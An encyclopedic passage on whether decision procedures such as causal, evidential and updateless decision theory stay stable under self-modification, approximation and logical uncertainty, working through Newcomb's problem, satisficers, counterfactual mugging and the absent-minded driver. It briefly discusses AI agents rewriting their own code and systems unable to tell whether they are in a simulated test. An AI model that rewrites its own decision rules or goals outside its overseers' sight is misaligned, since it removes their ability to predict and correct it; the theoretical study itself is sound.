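# Whether a decision procedure stays stable when it rewrites itself, is only approximated, or revises its own calculations

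## Decision procedures and what it means for one to be stable

A decision procedure is a rule that takes an agent's beliefs, goals and available actions and returns an action. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists study such rules in decision theory. They mostly hold the rule fixed and judge the actions that follow from it. A smaller literature examines whether an agent that could choose how it will decide from now on would keep its current rule. The agent may be a person forming habits or a program that can edit its own source code.

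Whether a decision procedure is stable matters to anyone who wants to predict how an agent will behave, because a proof about what the agent does under its present rule stops applying once the agent drops that rule.

### Expected utility, priors and policies

The main rules in dispute all maximise expected utility. An agent attaches a number, a utility, to each way things might turn out, with higher numbers for outcomes it likes better. The expected utility of an act is the average of those numbers, weighted by probability:

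$$EU(a) = \sum_s P(s \text{ if } a)\, U(s, a)$$

Here $s$ runs over the possible states of the world, and $U(s,a)$ is the utility of doing $a$ in state $s$. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who reasons that he should not study, because the effort is wasted whether he is going to pass or fail. His mistake is ignoring that studying changes his probability of passing. Suppose passing has a utility of 100, the effort of studying has a utility of −10, and studying raises the probability of passing from 0.4 to 0.8. Then the expected utility of studying is 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70, and that of not studying is 0.4 × 100 = 40.

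An agent's prior is the set of probabilities it holds before it takes its observations into account. Ordinarily an agent updates by replacing the prior with probabilities conditional on what it has seen, and then looks for the best action. It could instead choose a policy, a plan that assigns an action to every observation it might make. A driver who may meet a red or a green light, and can stop or go at either, has two actions but four policies. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) write a policy as a function π from observations to actions, and they count the agent's memories as part of what it observes.

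### Three rules, tried on two problems

Three decision procedures recur in the literature on stability.

- Causal decision theory (CDT): choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility.
- Evidential decision theory (EDT): choose the act that gives the highest expected utility when you condition on having done it.
- Updateless decision theory (UDT): choose the response that looks best from your prior, before you learned what you now observe.

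CDT and EDT differ over how to read "$P(s \text{ if } a)$". For EDT it is the ordinary conditional probability $P(s \mid a)$, which measures how likely $s$ is on the news that the agent does $a$. For CDT only the act's influence counts, so a state that the act cannot affect keeps the same probability whatever the agent does. UDT departs from both by leaving out the update. In the version where the agent picks a whole policy at once (there is also one that picks responses singly), Demski and colleagues write the rule as

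$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \; E_p(u \mid \pi^* = \pi)$$

where $p$ is the prior, $u$ is utility and $\pi^*$ is the agent's own policy.

Newcomb's problem is the standard test. The physicist William Newcomb devised it and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor has already forecast the choice, and put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if it predicted the agent would take that box alone. Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time, whichever choice the agent makes.

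An EDT agent treats its own choice as evidence about the forecast. Taking one box is worth 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000, and taking both is worth 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000. So it takes one box, and would do the same with any predictor whose accuracy exceeds 50.05%. A CDT agent reasons that the money is already in the box or it isn't. If $q$ is the probability that the box is full, taking one box is worth $1,000,000 × $q$ and taking both is worth $1,000 more for every value of $q$, so it takes both. A UDT agent uses its prior to evaluate the policies of taking one box and taking both. They are worth $900,000 and $101,000, so it takes one box.

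The prisoner's dilemma against a copy has the same structure without the oracle. In the version in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), two identical deterministic agents must cooperate or defect without communicating, and each knows that the other is identical. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. A CDT agent treats its copy's move as fixed. If the copy cooperates with probability $p$, cooperating is worth $2p$ and defecting is worth $3p + (1-p) = 2p + 1$, so the agent defects. Its copy does too, and each gets 1. An EDT agent notes that the moves must match, compares 2 with 1, and cooperates. A UDT agent also cooperates, because a single algorithm determines both moves.

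Cooperating can still be the better choice when the other player isn't an exact copy. If the other player's move matches the agent's 90% of the time, conditioning on the agent's own move gives an expected payoff of 1.8 for cooperating and 1.2 for defecting. Cooperating has the higher expected payoff whenever the match rate is above 75%. It remains unclear how a UDT agent should work out, in general, what would follow if its algorithm returned a different answer. Soares and Fallenstein had only partial attempts at a formal account of this, none of them satisfactory.

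EDT and UDT agree on both problems but differ on a variant of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) discusses this variant, which is due to Allan Gibbard and William Harper. An EDT agent takes both boxes whatever it sees, because it prefers $1,001,000 to $1,000,000 if the first box holds a million and $1,000 to nothing if that box is empty. A near-perfect predictor foresees this and leaves the first box empty, so the agent gets $1,000. A UDT agent judges policies from its prior, finds that "take one box whatever I see" is worth about $1,000,000, and follows that policy even when it can see both sums. The two theories also differ in counterfactual mugging, where a predictor asks for money after a coin toss has gone against the agent.

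Philosophers still disagree about who is right. Causal decision theorists grant that one-boxers leave richer, but they reply, following Gibbard and Harper, that a good predictor can reward irrationality and that the rewards do not make the act rational. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, a causal theorist can hold that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box but irrational to take one box when the time comes. That position may be coherent, but it judges an act separately from being an agent who acts that way, and stability concerns how the agent itself judges being such an agent.

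### Dynamic consistency, reflective consistency, reflective stability

An agent is dynamically consistent if, at each later point, it makes the choice its best earlier plan prescribed. The classic example of inconsistency is Ulysses, who plans to sail past the Sirens but foresees that he will want to steer towards them once he hears them, so he has himself bound to the mast. An agent whose later choices matched its plan would not need to be bound and would avoid the disadvantages of it.

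An agent is reflectively consistent if it does not strictly prefer to replace its decision procedure. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), introduced the idea as a generalisation of dynamic consistency. Every dynamically inconsistent agent is also reflectively inconsistent, because it wishes that its future decision procedure would choose differently (Yudkowsky 2010, *Timeless Decision Theory*).

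A decision procedure can be reflectively inconsistent without being dynamically inconsistent, and Newcomb's problem illustrates the difference. A causal theorist can deny that CDT is dynamically inconsistent there, because the agent prefers $1,001,000 to $1,000,000 at every moment. It wants to commit early only because an early commitment also causes the predictor to fill the box. Yudkowsky disputes this defence, but the charge of reflective inconsistency does not depend on who is right. Before an accurate predictor makes its forecast, a CDT agent expects $1,000 if it keeps its rule and $1,000,000 if it adds an exception for Newcomb's problem, so it prefers the edited rule on causal grounds.

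An agent's wish to change its decision procedure doesn't always show that the procedure is defective. Yudkowsky imagines a superintelligence that reads the agent's thoughts and will kill the agent's daughter unless the agent chooses between two boxes by alphabetical order, without weighing consequences. Any sensible agent that could rewrite itself to choose this way would do so. He therefore counts reflective inconsistency as a defect only on problems where the payoff depends on what the agent decides and not on the algorithm that produced the decision. He thinks Newcomb's problem meets this condition because the predictor responds only to which boxes the agent will take. An agent can also be reflectively consistent for an uninteresting reason. If it put enormous utility on reasoning causally for its own sake, it would refuse every bribe to change.

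Reflective stability is a different requirement, and it is always relative to some property. An agent is reflectively stable in a property if it approves only successors that keep that property. A successor is the agent that exists after a self-modification, or a new agent that the first one builds. Yudkowsky's stock example, in *Reflective stability*, is an agent that wants only paperclips. Its goal is stable because it builds only successors that also want paperclips, since any others would make fewer. Calling a goal stable doesn't mean it is good. Stability in one respect also doesn't guarantee consistency in another. For example, a paperclip maximiser that follows CDT would keep its goal but still change its decision rule before meeting Newcomb's predictor.

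### The satisficer

The usual example for distinguishing reflective consistency from reflective stability is the satisficer, an agent that accepts any option whose expected utility reaches a threshold. Suppose utility is the number of paperclips and the threshold is 9. The agent can build another satisficer, from which it expects 9.5 paperclips, or a maximiser, from which it expects 14. Both options meet the threshold, so it accepts either. The agent is reflectively consistent because it does not strictly prefer to stop being a satisficer, but it is not reflectively stable because it would also accept a successor that isn't one.

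Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argued that this indifference tends to lead a satisficer to rewrite itself as a maximiser. Unless other agents punish maximisers, a maximiser yields at least as much expected utility as a satisficer with the same utility function. If carrying out a good plan is complicated and rewriting oneself is simple, the rewrite is the easier way to reach the satisficer's threshold. But this doesn't mean the satisficer prefers the rewrite, and if it already has an adequate plan, it has no reason to look for another.

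BruceyB, a commenter on Armstrong's post, gave an example in which the satisficer has to become a maximiser to meet its threshold. A game show opens with a coin toss. The loser gets 8 paperclips. The winner is offered 9 and, if it refuses, is offered 10. A satisficer with a threshold of 9 knows that it will accept the 9, so its expected winnings are (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which is too low. If it rewrote itself as a maximiser, it would hold out for the 10, and its expected winnings would be (8 + 10)/2 = 9, which is enough.

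So the textbook verdict needs a condition: a satisficer is reflectively consistent where remaining a satisficer is good enough. It fails on the game show because it is dynamically inconsistent. Its only acceptable plan beforehand is to refuse the 9, but it takes them once they are on offer. A satisficer that fixed its policy in advance, as a UDT agent does, would refuse them and have no need to rewrite itself. An agent that maximises a capped utility, counting every paperclip up to 9 and none after, would not need to rewrite itself either, because its prospects are 8.5 under either rule. Armstrong replied to a similar proposal that such an agent is already a maximiser, only with a bounded utility function.

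Researchers do not keep these terms separate. They describe a property as "tiling" when it persists because each version of an agent is content to leave it in the next, as a tile repeats across a floor. In *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski treats tiling agents and reflective consistency as the same problem. This is harmless for many purposes, but the distinction matters when a theorem shows only that an agent never *strictly* prefers to rewrite itself. The agent may still be indifferent to rewriting itself, and an indifferent agent can drift as the satisficer does.

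### Where the question came from

In 1982 the philosopher Brian Skyrms pointed out that choosing a method for a series of decisions "is itself a decision problem", so one can apply a rule to the choice of rules and see whether it recommends itself. Meacham made the idea precise by saying that a rule recommends itself, given certain beliefs and utilities, when the strategies its followers would carry out are among those the rule ranks highest. He considered only agents who expect to update properly, keep their utilities and follow their rule. This excludes, for example, someone who knows that a coin landed heads but will have forgotten it by the time she can bet. She has reason to wish for a rule of always betting on heads, but only because of her memory loss. Meacham found that even for the agents he considered, neither CDT nor EDT recommends itself in every case.

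Yudkowsky came to the problem from self-modifying artificial intelligence. His timeless decision theory, as summarized in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), tells an agent to choose as though it controlled the output of the abstract computation it carries out. Dai drew on the same discussions in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) for what became UDT. Dai asked what a program should return on a given input when the world may run that program in several places. Dai's answer included no explicit step of updating on the input.

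MIRI then made stability part of a research programme. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) argued that people may build a system that then builds, or becomes, a far more capable one. The later system's behaviour would then depend on how well the earlier one reasoned about the change. Their companion paper on decision theory argues that a CDT agent left to repair its own decision rule would fix only part of what is wrong with it, even though it has every incentive to improve.

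### Three disturbances

An idealised agent stands outside its world, knows everything that follows from its beliefs and never changes. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes an agent that is instead part of the world, made of pieces it can alter, and much smaller than the world it is trying to model. These differences cause three kinds of problems for a decision procedure.

The agent can rewrite its procedure. For example, a shopper who knows she buys on impulse may adopt a rule of waiting a week before any large purchase. In doing so, she uses her old way of deciding to choose its replacement.

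An agent can also lack the computing power to apply the procedure exactly. A chess player cannot search every possible game, so he looks a few moves ahead and relies on rules of thumb. Even if a perfect player would have no reason to change how it chooses moves, this limited player may have excellent reasons to change his method but no reliable way to tell a better rule of thumb from a worse one.

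Finally, an agent's conclusions can change as it thinks, even without new evidence. A diner who has seen every price on the menu might guess that the bill will come to $60, then add it up and get $74. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of a box containing an elaborate contraption that drops a ball into one of two chutes. A person may know every part of the machine and still not know where the ball will come out. This is called logical uncertainty, and it concerns facts that follow from what one knows but that one has not yet computed. An agent can also be logically uncertain about its own behaviour, since what a program will do follows from its code. This is especially awkward for UDT, because a UDT agent acts as its earlier self would have wanted. Demski and Garrabrant point out that this makes sense only if the earlier self could foresee every situation. An earlier self that has not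 finished its calculations may not be able to, just as the diner did not foresee the $74 bill before adding it up.

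## When later choices match earlier plans

In many ordinary decisions, an agent that picks the best action each time it has to act carries out the best plan it could have made at the start. It is then dynamically consistent and has no reason to bind itself. This depends on certain conditions, each of which fails in some decision problem.

### Why the best plan is usually best at each step

Suppose a fruit grower will hear a forecast tonight and then decide whether to cover her trees. Covering them costs $20. Leaving them bare costs $100 if there is a frost. There is a 30% chance of a frost warning, and frost follows 80% of warnings and 10% of forecasts without one. Her expected utility from a policy π is a sum over the observations $o$ she might make:

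$$EU(\pi) = \sum_{o} P(o)\, E[u \mid o, \pi(o)]$$

The action she plans for an observation appears in only one term of the sum, so she maximizes the sum by maximizing each term. Since $P(o)$ doesn't depend on her action, the best planned response to $o$ is the action with the highest $E[u \mid o, a]$. An agent that updates by Bayes' rule calculates this same quantity after seeing $o$. After a warning, covering costs $20 and not covering costs $80 on average. Without a warning, covering still costs $20, but not covering costs $10 on average. So she covers only after a warning, at an expected cost of 0.3 × $20 + 0.7 × $10 = $13. Always covering would cost $20, and never covering would cost $31 on average.

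An agent facing several choices in a row can solve the last one first for every possible history, treat the result as the payoff of the choice before it, and work backwards. To follow the resulting plan, it must remember the history when it acts. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, state the general result that for an agent with perfect recall, the optimal strategies are exactly the time-consistent ones. A strategy is time consistent if the agent never reaches a point where another strategy for the remaining choices has a higher expected payoff. Points the agent has no chance of reaching don't count, because they don't affect the strategy's expected payoff.

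The derivation assumes that the agent's utilities stay fixed, that it updates by Bayes' rule and that it forgets nothing. It also assumes that what the agent would do on seeing $o$ affects neither the chance of seeing $o$ nor the payoffs after other observations. Demski and colleagues use a similar sum to say when a UDT agent acts as if it had updated. Let φ be the supposition that the agent responds to one particular observation in a certain way. Then

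$$E(u \mid \varphi) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid \varphi)\, E(u \mid \varphi, o)$$

If φ has a negligible effect on the probabilities and on the expected utilities in the other branches, the choice depends only on the term that an updating agent would consider.

Simple examples show how two of the conditions can fail. Suppose the grower misjudges the evidence and treats frost as 30% likely even without a warning. She will then cover the trees every night, at a cost of $20. If she foresees this, she should be willing to pay up to $7 for a machine that covers them only after a warning. The condition on the chance of an observation fails in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, because an agent's disposition to take both boxes on seeing a million dollars makes it unlikely to see the money.

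### Discounting by distance

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked whether a consumer who plans how to use up a fixed stock will follow the plan if nothing unexpected happens. At time $\tau$, the consumer multiplies the utility of consuming at a later time $t$ by a weight $\lambda(t-\tau)$, which depends only on how far off $t$ is. As time passes, the relative weight of two given dates usually changes. It stays the same only if the consumer discounts at a constant rate, so that $\lambda(t-\tau) = k^{t-\tau}$ for some constant $k$.

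For example, suppose a consumer gives utility a weight of 1 in the present, 0.6 a year ahead and 0.54 two years ahead, and can have 100 units of utility next year or 120 the year after. Today these options are worth 60 and 64.8, so the consumer plans to wait. A year later they are worth 100 and 72, so the consumer takes the 100 instead. With weights of 1, 0.9 and 0.81, the options are worth 90 and 97.2 today and 100 and 108 a year later, so the consumer waits as planned.

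Later choices can depart from earlier plans when a person weights a date by how far away it is, but caring more about particular dates doesn't cause this. In Strotz's example, a man looks forward to drinking champagne on 26 September. If he gives that date extra weight because it is his birthday, the weight doesn't change as the day approaches, so his plans stay consistent.

A limited planning horizon can have the same effect. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, note that an agent with a sliding horizon of fixed size is time inconsistent, whereas one with a fixed lifetime is consistent. For example, if a store of food grows every day, an agent that cares only about today and tomorrow plans on Monday to eat everything on Tuesday. On Tuesday it prefers to wait until Wednesday, and it postpones again each day, so it never eats.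 An agent whose lifetime ends on Friday plans from the start to eat on Friday and carries out that plan.

Strotz called a consumer who fails to foresee the change a spendthrift. Someone who does foresee it can precommit, even at a loss. In the example with 100 and 120 units, the consumer would give up as much as 4.8 units today to rule out taking the early payment. Strotz himself had his salary spread over twelve months instead of nine, although this meant giving up interest he could have used. The alternative, which he called consistent planning, is to reject every plan one won't follow and choose the best of the others. He thought people would precommit more often if they were surer of their future tastes and opportunities.

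### Preferences that violate expected utility

Shefrin (2025) describes a second kind of dynamic inconsistency, in which people plan which risks they will accept and then change their minds as events unfold. This can happen without discounting. Many people prefer a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. An expected utility maximiser cannot have both preferences, because the second pair is the first with each chance of winning divided by four.

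The second pair can be turned into a two-stage game. The game has a 75% chance of ending at once and paying nothing. Otherwise, the player chooses between $3,000 for certain and an 80% chance of $4,000. From the start, planning to gamble gives her a 20% chance of $4,000, and planning to take the sure money gives her a 25% chance of $3,000. She plans to gamble. But if the game continues and she considers the remaining choice by itself, she prefers the sure $3,000.

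A naive chooser makes the plan without realizing that she will abandon it, which can lose her money. Suppose she starts with a ticket that pays $3,000 if the game continues. She pays $1 to exchange it for the gamble and then, if the game does continue, another $1 to change back. Whatever happens, she ends up with less than if she had kept the ticket. A sophisticated chooser predicts the second exchange and so declines the first, but she would pay for a contract that held her to the gamble. A resolute chooser needs no such contract. She decides to gamble and later does so because that was the plan.

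Peter Hammond, Mark Machina and Edward McClennen disagreed about what such cases show. Hammond argued in 1988 that a rational choice depends only on the consequences that are still possible. If an agent meets this condition in every decision tree and its choices match its plans, it must obey the independence axiom of expected utility theory. Under this axiom, mixing two prospects with the same third one, in the same proportions, never reverses the agent's preference between them. On this view, the preferences in the example are at fault.

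Machina replied in 1989 that Hammond's condition assumes what is in dispute. For someone with these preferences, a risk she has already run can still matter to what is best now. His example is a mother with one treat and two children, who would rather toss a coin than choose which child gets it. After her daughter wins the toss, her son could point out that she still prefers tossing a coin to giving his sister the treat. She refuses to toss again because he has had his chance. Similarly, the player who has survived a 75% chance of getting nothing may still want to gamble, even though she would take the $3,000 if offered the same choice without that earlier risk.

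McClennen defended resolute choice in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). Unlike Machina's agent, which wants to carry out the plan when the time comes, McClennen's agent might prefer the other option if it considered the later choice in isolation. It lets the plan override that preference, so it can follow through without spending resources to bind itself beforehand.

Hammond's condition describes expected utility maximisers well. Tarsney (2025) explains in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that such an agent ranks the remaining parts of a decision tree the same way, whatever the rest of the tree looks like and whatever it chose before. It is less clear that every rational agent must rank options this way. Tarsney doubts the argument that optimisation would weed out other agents because they are open to sure losses. In the ticket example, only the naive chooser loses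 money for nothing, so the example supports foresight or resoluteness at least as well as it supports expected utility.

### Counterfactual mugging

An agent can have fixed utilities, maximise expected utility and remember everything, and still depart from its best plan. In counterfactual mugging, a perfect and honest predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have handed over the $10 on heads. Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) posed the problem with $100 and $10,000 instead.

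Before the toss, the policy of paying is worth 0.5 × (−$10) + 0.5 × $100 = $45, and refusing is worth nothing. After the coin lands heads, paying costs $10 and gains nothing. The two calculations differ because the payoff on tails depends on what the agent would do on heads, so the planned action affects both terms of the sum before the toss. CDT and EDT agents that have updated on heads refuse to pay, while a UDT agent pays.

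An agent that expects to refuse would pay up to $45 before the toss to bind itself. A contract with a penalty of more than $10 for refusing would be enough. Once the agent has seen heads, it wouldn't pay anything for such a contract. In Nesov's story, the agent first hears about the game after the coin has landed, so it had no chance to sign a contract and has no earlier plan to stick to. An agent that follows UDT still pays, because it acts on the plan that would have been best from the prior, whether or not it ever made that plan.

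Commenters on Nesov's post objected that there might just as well be a second predictor who rewards people for refusing. Suppose this one pays $100 to anyone who would refuse the first, and let $q$ be the prior probability of meeting it instead of the first. Then paying is worth $45 × (1 − $q$) and refusing is worth $100 × $q$, so paying is the better policy only if $q$ is below 9/29, or about 31%. This doesn't count against choosing whole policies, but it does mean that the choice is only as good as the prior. (Further variants, in which the agent sees evidence about the coin or a mathematical fact replaces the toss, make this dependence harder to handle.)

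A more basic objection is that the coin has landed heads, so nobody will receive the $100. An agent can agree that paying was the better policy and still see no reason to lose $10 now. One way to challenge this objection is to make the game symmetric. The predictor asks for $10 however the coin lands, then pays $100 if the agent would also have paid after the opposite result. An agent that always pays gains $90 for certain, and one that always refuses gets nothing. This makes refusing look worse in the symmetric game, but it doesn't settle the original problem, in which paying leaves the agent poorer on heads.

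### The absent-minded driver

Imperfect memory causes a different kind of conflict. In Piccione and Rubinstein's example, a driver sits in a bar and plans his trip home. To get home he must take the second exit from the highway, for a payoff of 4. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, with a payoff of 0, and if he drives past both he has to spend the night in a motel, with a payoff of 1. The junctions look the same, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed the other.

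All he can plan is a probability $q$ of continuing, which applies at both junctions. The plan is worth

$$4q(1-q) + q^2 = 4q - 3q^2$$

The expected utility is highest at $q$ = 2/3, where it equals 4/3, compared with 1 for always continuing. The same $q$ applies at both junctions, so the expected utility doesn't split into a separate term for each.

Now he reaches a junction. With $q$ = 2/3 he passes the first junction on two trips out of three, so 60% of his arrivals at a junction are at the first one. Suppose he therefore assigns probability 0.6 to being at the first junction and considers continuing with some new probability $r$. His expected payoff is 0.6 × (4$r$ − 3$r^2$) + 0.4 × (4 − 3$r$), which is 1.6 if he keeps to 2/3 but 1.8 if he switches to 1/3. He wants to revise the plan, although he always knew he would reach a junction and his preferences haven't changed.

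If he reasons like this at every junction, he will continue with probability 1/3 each time, and the trip will be worth 1. His mistake is combining a new rule with a belief that came from the old one. A driver who continues a third of the time should assign probability 0.75 to being at the first junction. The only rule he would not want to revise, given the beliefs that go with it, is to continue with probability 4/9. That is worth 32/27, or about 1.19, which is less than 4/3.

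Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, replied that "there is no paradox or inconsistency". At a junction, the driver decides only what to do there, so he should hold his choice at the other junction fixed at 2/3. Exiting is then worth 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. Continuing is worth 0.6 × (4 × 1/3 + 1 × 2/3) + 0.4 × 1, which is also 1.6, so he has no reason to change the plan.

Piccione and Rubinstein had considered this approach in their original paper and proved that an optimal plan always passes the test. They doubted that it was the only reasonable one. In Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, they asked why the driver should treat a change of mind as a single event when he will face identical circumstances at the next junction. How much he would pay in the bar to bind himself to 2/3 depends on how he expects to reason on the road:

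| How he reasons at a junction | Probability of continuing | Worth of the trip | Most he would pay to bind himself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes only the present choice | 2/3 | 1.33 | 0 |
| Changes both, with beliefs that fit the new rule | 4/9 | 1.19 | 0.15 |
| Changes both, with beliefs from the old plan | 1/3 | 1.00 | 0.33 |

Piccione and Rubinstein also let the driver's program rewrite itself. At each junction the program computes a rule, and the driver may then erase the program and install another that continues with a fixed probability from then on. They thought a rational driver should intuitively always keep the program. But if the program's rule is to continue with probability 2/3 and the replacement continues with probability 1/3, a driver who assumes he kept the program earlier again expects 1.6 from keeping it and 1.8 from replacing it, so he wants to replace it.

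In this case the wish to rewrite is partly justified. If the driver knew about the offer in the bar, he could plan to accept it at random a quarter of the time, and the trip would be worth 1.375 instead of 1.333. The new program acts as a crude memory, because a driver who installs it at the first junction is more likely to exit at the second. Accepting every time would lower the value to 1. So an agent's wish to replace its program doesn't always conflict with its best earlier plan, since the option to replace it may have changed which plan is best.

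Later work has connected the dispute to the difference between CDT and EDT. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) studies two tests of a plan. In the causal test, the agent changes its action once and assumes it will follow the plan everywhere else, as Aumann and colleagues recommend. In the evidential test, the agent supposes that it makes the same change in every indistinguishable situation. Each test has its own way of forming beliefs. The causal test counts every arrival at a junction, which gives the 0.6. The evidential test counts each trip once and also revises the agent's beliefs about how it got there, so the driver repeats the calculation he made in the bar. The plan that is best in advance passes both tests.

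A plan can pass the causal test without being the best plan. Suppose someone puts a key in one of two drawers, will forget which, and will later have time to search only one. Using the left drawer both times is worth 1, using the right drawer both times is worth 2, and using different drawers is worth nothing. If she expects to search the left drawer, she should put the key there, and if she expects to have put it there, she should search there. Changing only one of these choices would leave her with nothing, yet beforehand she would give up as much as 1 to be sure of using the right drawer both times.

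With perfect recall, an agent can find the best plan efficiently. With imperfect recall, the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares several algorithms on 61 such problems, some modelled on AI systems that must delete private data or that cannot tell whether they are in a simulated test. A commercial solver that guarantees the best plan failed on all but tiny problems. Methods that look only for a plan passing the causal test could handle much larger ones. A forgetful agent may therefore have to settle for a plan it has no reason to depart from at any single step, without knowing whether committing to a different plan would give a better result.

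## What causal and evidential decision theory would rewrite themselves into

A person who expects to abandon a plan can bind herself for that one occasion. An agent that can edit its own code can also replace the decision rule that would make it abandon the plan. CDT and EDT agents both have reasons to do this, but the arguments so far suggest that each would install a rule that depends on when it made the edit, rather than become a UDT agent.

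### The successor a CDT agent would choose

Suppose a CDT agent can edit itself at noon and will face Newcomb's problem in the evening, with a predictor who is right 90% of the time. The agent judges each possible successor by the effects of installing it, which depend on when the predictor examines the agent.

If the predictor examines the agent after noon, the edit helps cause the forecast. A successor that takes one box can expect $900,000, compared with $101,000 for one that takes both, so the agent rewrites itself to take one box.

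If the predictor examined the agent's code at eleven, nothing the agent does at noon can change what the predictor saw. Whatever the chance that the opaque box will be full, a successor that takes both boxes can expect $1,000 more than one that takes only the opaque box, so a causal agent rewrites itself to take both. It does so even if the predictor won't fill the box until the afternoon and can work out from the old code which edit the agent will make. An accurate predictor will foresee this and leave the opaque box empty.

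The agent therefore installs a rule that takes one box if the forecast rests on information from after noon, and otherwise takes both. *Son of CDT*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, places this successor between CDT and UDT. The successor takes account of logical connections between its choice and other events, but only where those events are causally downstream of its creation.

Later descendants keep the same date. If the successor replaced "noon" with "three" in its rule at three o'clock, the new version would take both boxes whenever the predictor had examined the agent at one or two o'clock, and in those cases it could expect $799,000 less. But a CDT agent that got its first chance to edit itself at three would choose three. Two agents with the same original rule, goals and beliefs about the predictor would then treat a forecast made at one o'clock differently, only because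 one of them could edit itself earlier.

### Copies and stolen code

Soares and Fallenstein show the same shift in an agent that will play the prisoner's dilemma against its own copy. The agent can edit itself at time 1. At time 2 someone copies it, at time 3 each copy can edit itself, and at time 4 they play. As before, each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect.

At time 1, the agent sees that both copies will inherit any edit it makes. It edits itself to cooperate with its copy, because a successor that does so will get 2 and an unedited agent will get 1. If the agent doesn't make this edit at time 1, then at time 3 each copy regards the other's edit as causally independent of its own, so defecting looks better whatever the other does. Neither copy edits itself, and each gets 1.

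The agent's preferences are the same at both times, but the set of events it thinks it can influence changes, because a CDT agent works out that set afresh whenever it chooses. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that a CDT agent would edit itself to keep using the set from the moment of the edit. This protects it from the later shift, but it also means the agent keeps ignoring whatever it ignored at that moment.

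Their "retro blackmail" problem shows what this can cost. A researcher has the original source code of a wealthy software agent and can release a virus that would cost each of them $150 million unless the agent paid $100 million. The researcher dislikes risk and will release the virus only if confident that the agent will pay. Before the researcher decides, the agent can edit itself so that it would refuse to pay.

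An agent known to make that edit would never receive the threat. But the researcher forecasts the edit from the original code, and a CDT agent doesn't think its present choice can influence what that code implies. It treats the probability $p$ of an attack as fixed, so it expects to lose $150 million × $p$ with the edit and $100 million × $p$ without it. It therefore declines the edit, the researcher foresees this, and the attack goes ahead. If the agent were certain of being attacked, it would pay up to $49 million to stop someone else from installing the edit.

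Editing itself sooner would not help the agent, because even an edit in its first second comes after its original code was written. The only remedy is for the programmers to start with a different rule. So CDT's successor is a poor general procedure, although it is stable in the sense that it would not replace itself again.

The July 2026 essay *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* argues that the gap poses almost no threat to people, since nobody has been predicting their earlier selves in enough detail to tell which rule they would adopt. That seems right, but the argument is less reassuring for a program, because its original code may be archived unchanged and could be used to make that prediction.

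### The blackmail letter

EDT agents have a different weakness, which Soares and Fallenstein illustrate with another blackmailer. A software agent that trades shares thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal at a company it has invested in, which would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher who can predict the agent perfectly finds out whether there is a scandal. The researcher then sends a letter asking for $100 million, but only if exactly one of two things is true:

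- there is no scandal, and the agent will pay on receiving the letter;
- there is a scandal, and the agent will refuse.

The letter explains all this. An EDT agent that receives it reasons that if it pays, there is no scandal and it loses $100 million, whereas if it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million, so it pays. But paying does nothing to prevent a scandal and only makes the agent the kind that gets such letters when there is no scandal.

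Before any letter arrives, the same agent can compare the two policies:

| Policy | When the letter arrives | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | No scandal (99.6%) | 0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million = $100.2 million |
| Refuse | Scandal (0.4%) | 0.004 × $150 million = $0.6 million |

An EDT agent would commit to refusing at this stage, because the commitment is no evidence of a scandal. It would pay up to $99.6 million for a way to commit. A CDT agent doesn't need to commit here, because it refuses anyway when the letter comes.

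The philosopher Ellery Eells defended EDT against some cases of this kind. If an act is evidence of bad news only because some motive causes both, an agent that already knows its motives learns nothing more about the news from the act. Soares and Fallenstein designed the letter so that this defence would not work. However well the agent knows its own mind, the letter's conditions guarantee that there is a scandal whenever it refuses.

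### The successor an EDT agent would choose

Finnveden argues in *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* that an EDT agent would not always rewrite itself into an updateless EDT agent, which still conditions on its own choice but uses the probabilities it had before its observations. Updateless EDT is the natural form of UDT for an EDT agent to adopt, and one might expect the agent to adopt it because a UDT agent also refuses the letter.

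In Finnveden's example, Alice and Bob each deploy a program, and the two programs then play a game in which each can pay $1 to send the other side $10. Alice can deploy either a program that never pays or an updateless EDT program. She thinks Bob is equally likely to deploy either kind. Two updateless EDT programs would almost certainly make the same choice.

Once deployed, Alice's updateless program would treat its own choice as evidence about its counterpart's. Paying would be worth −$1 + 0.5 × $10 = $4 and not paying about $0, so it would pay.

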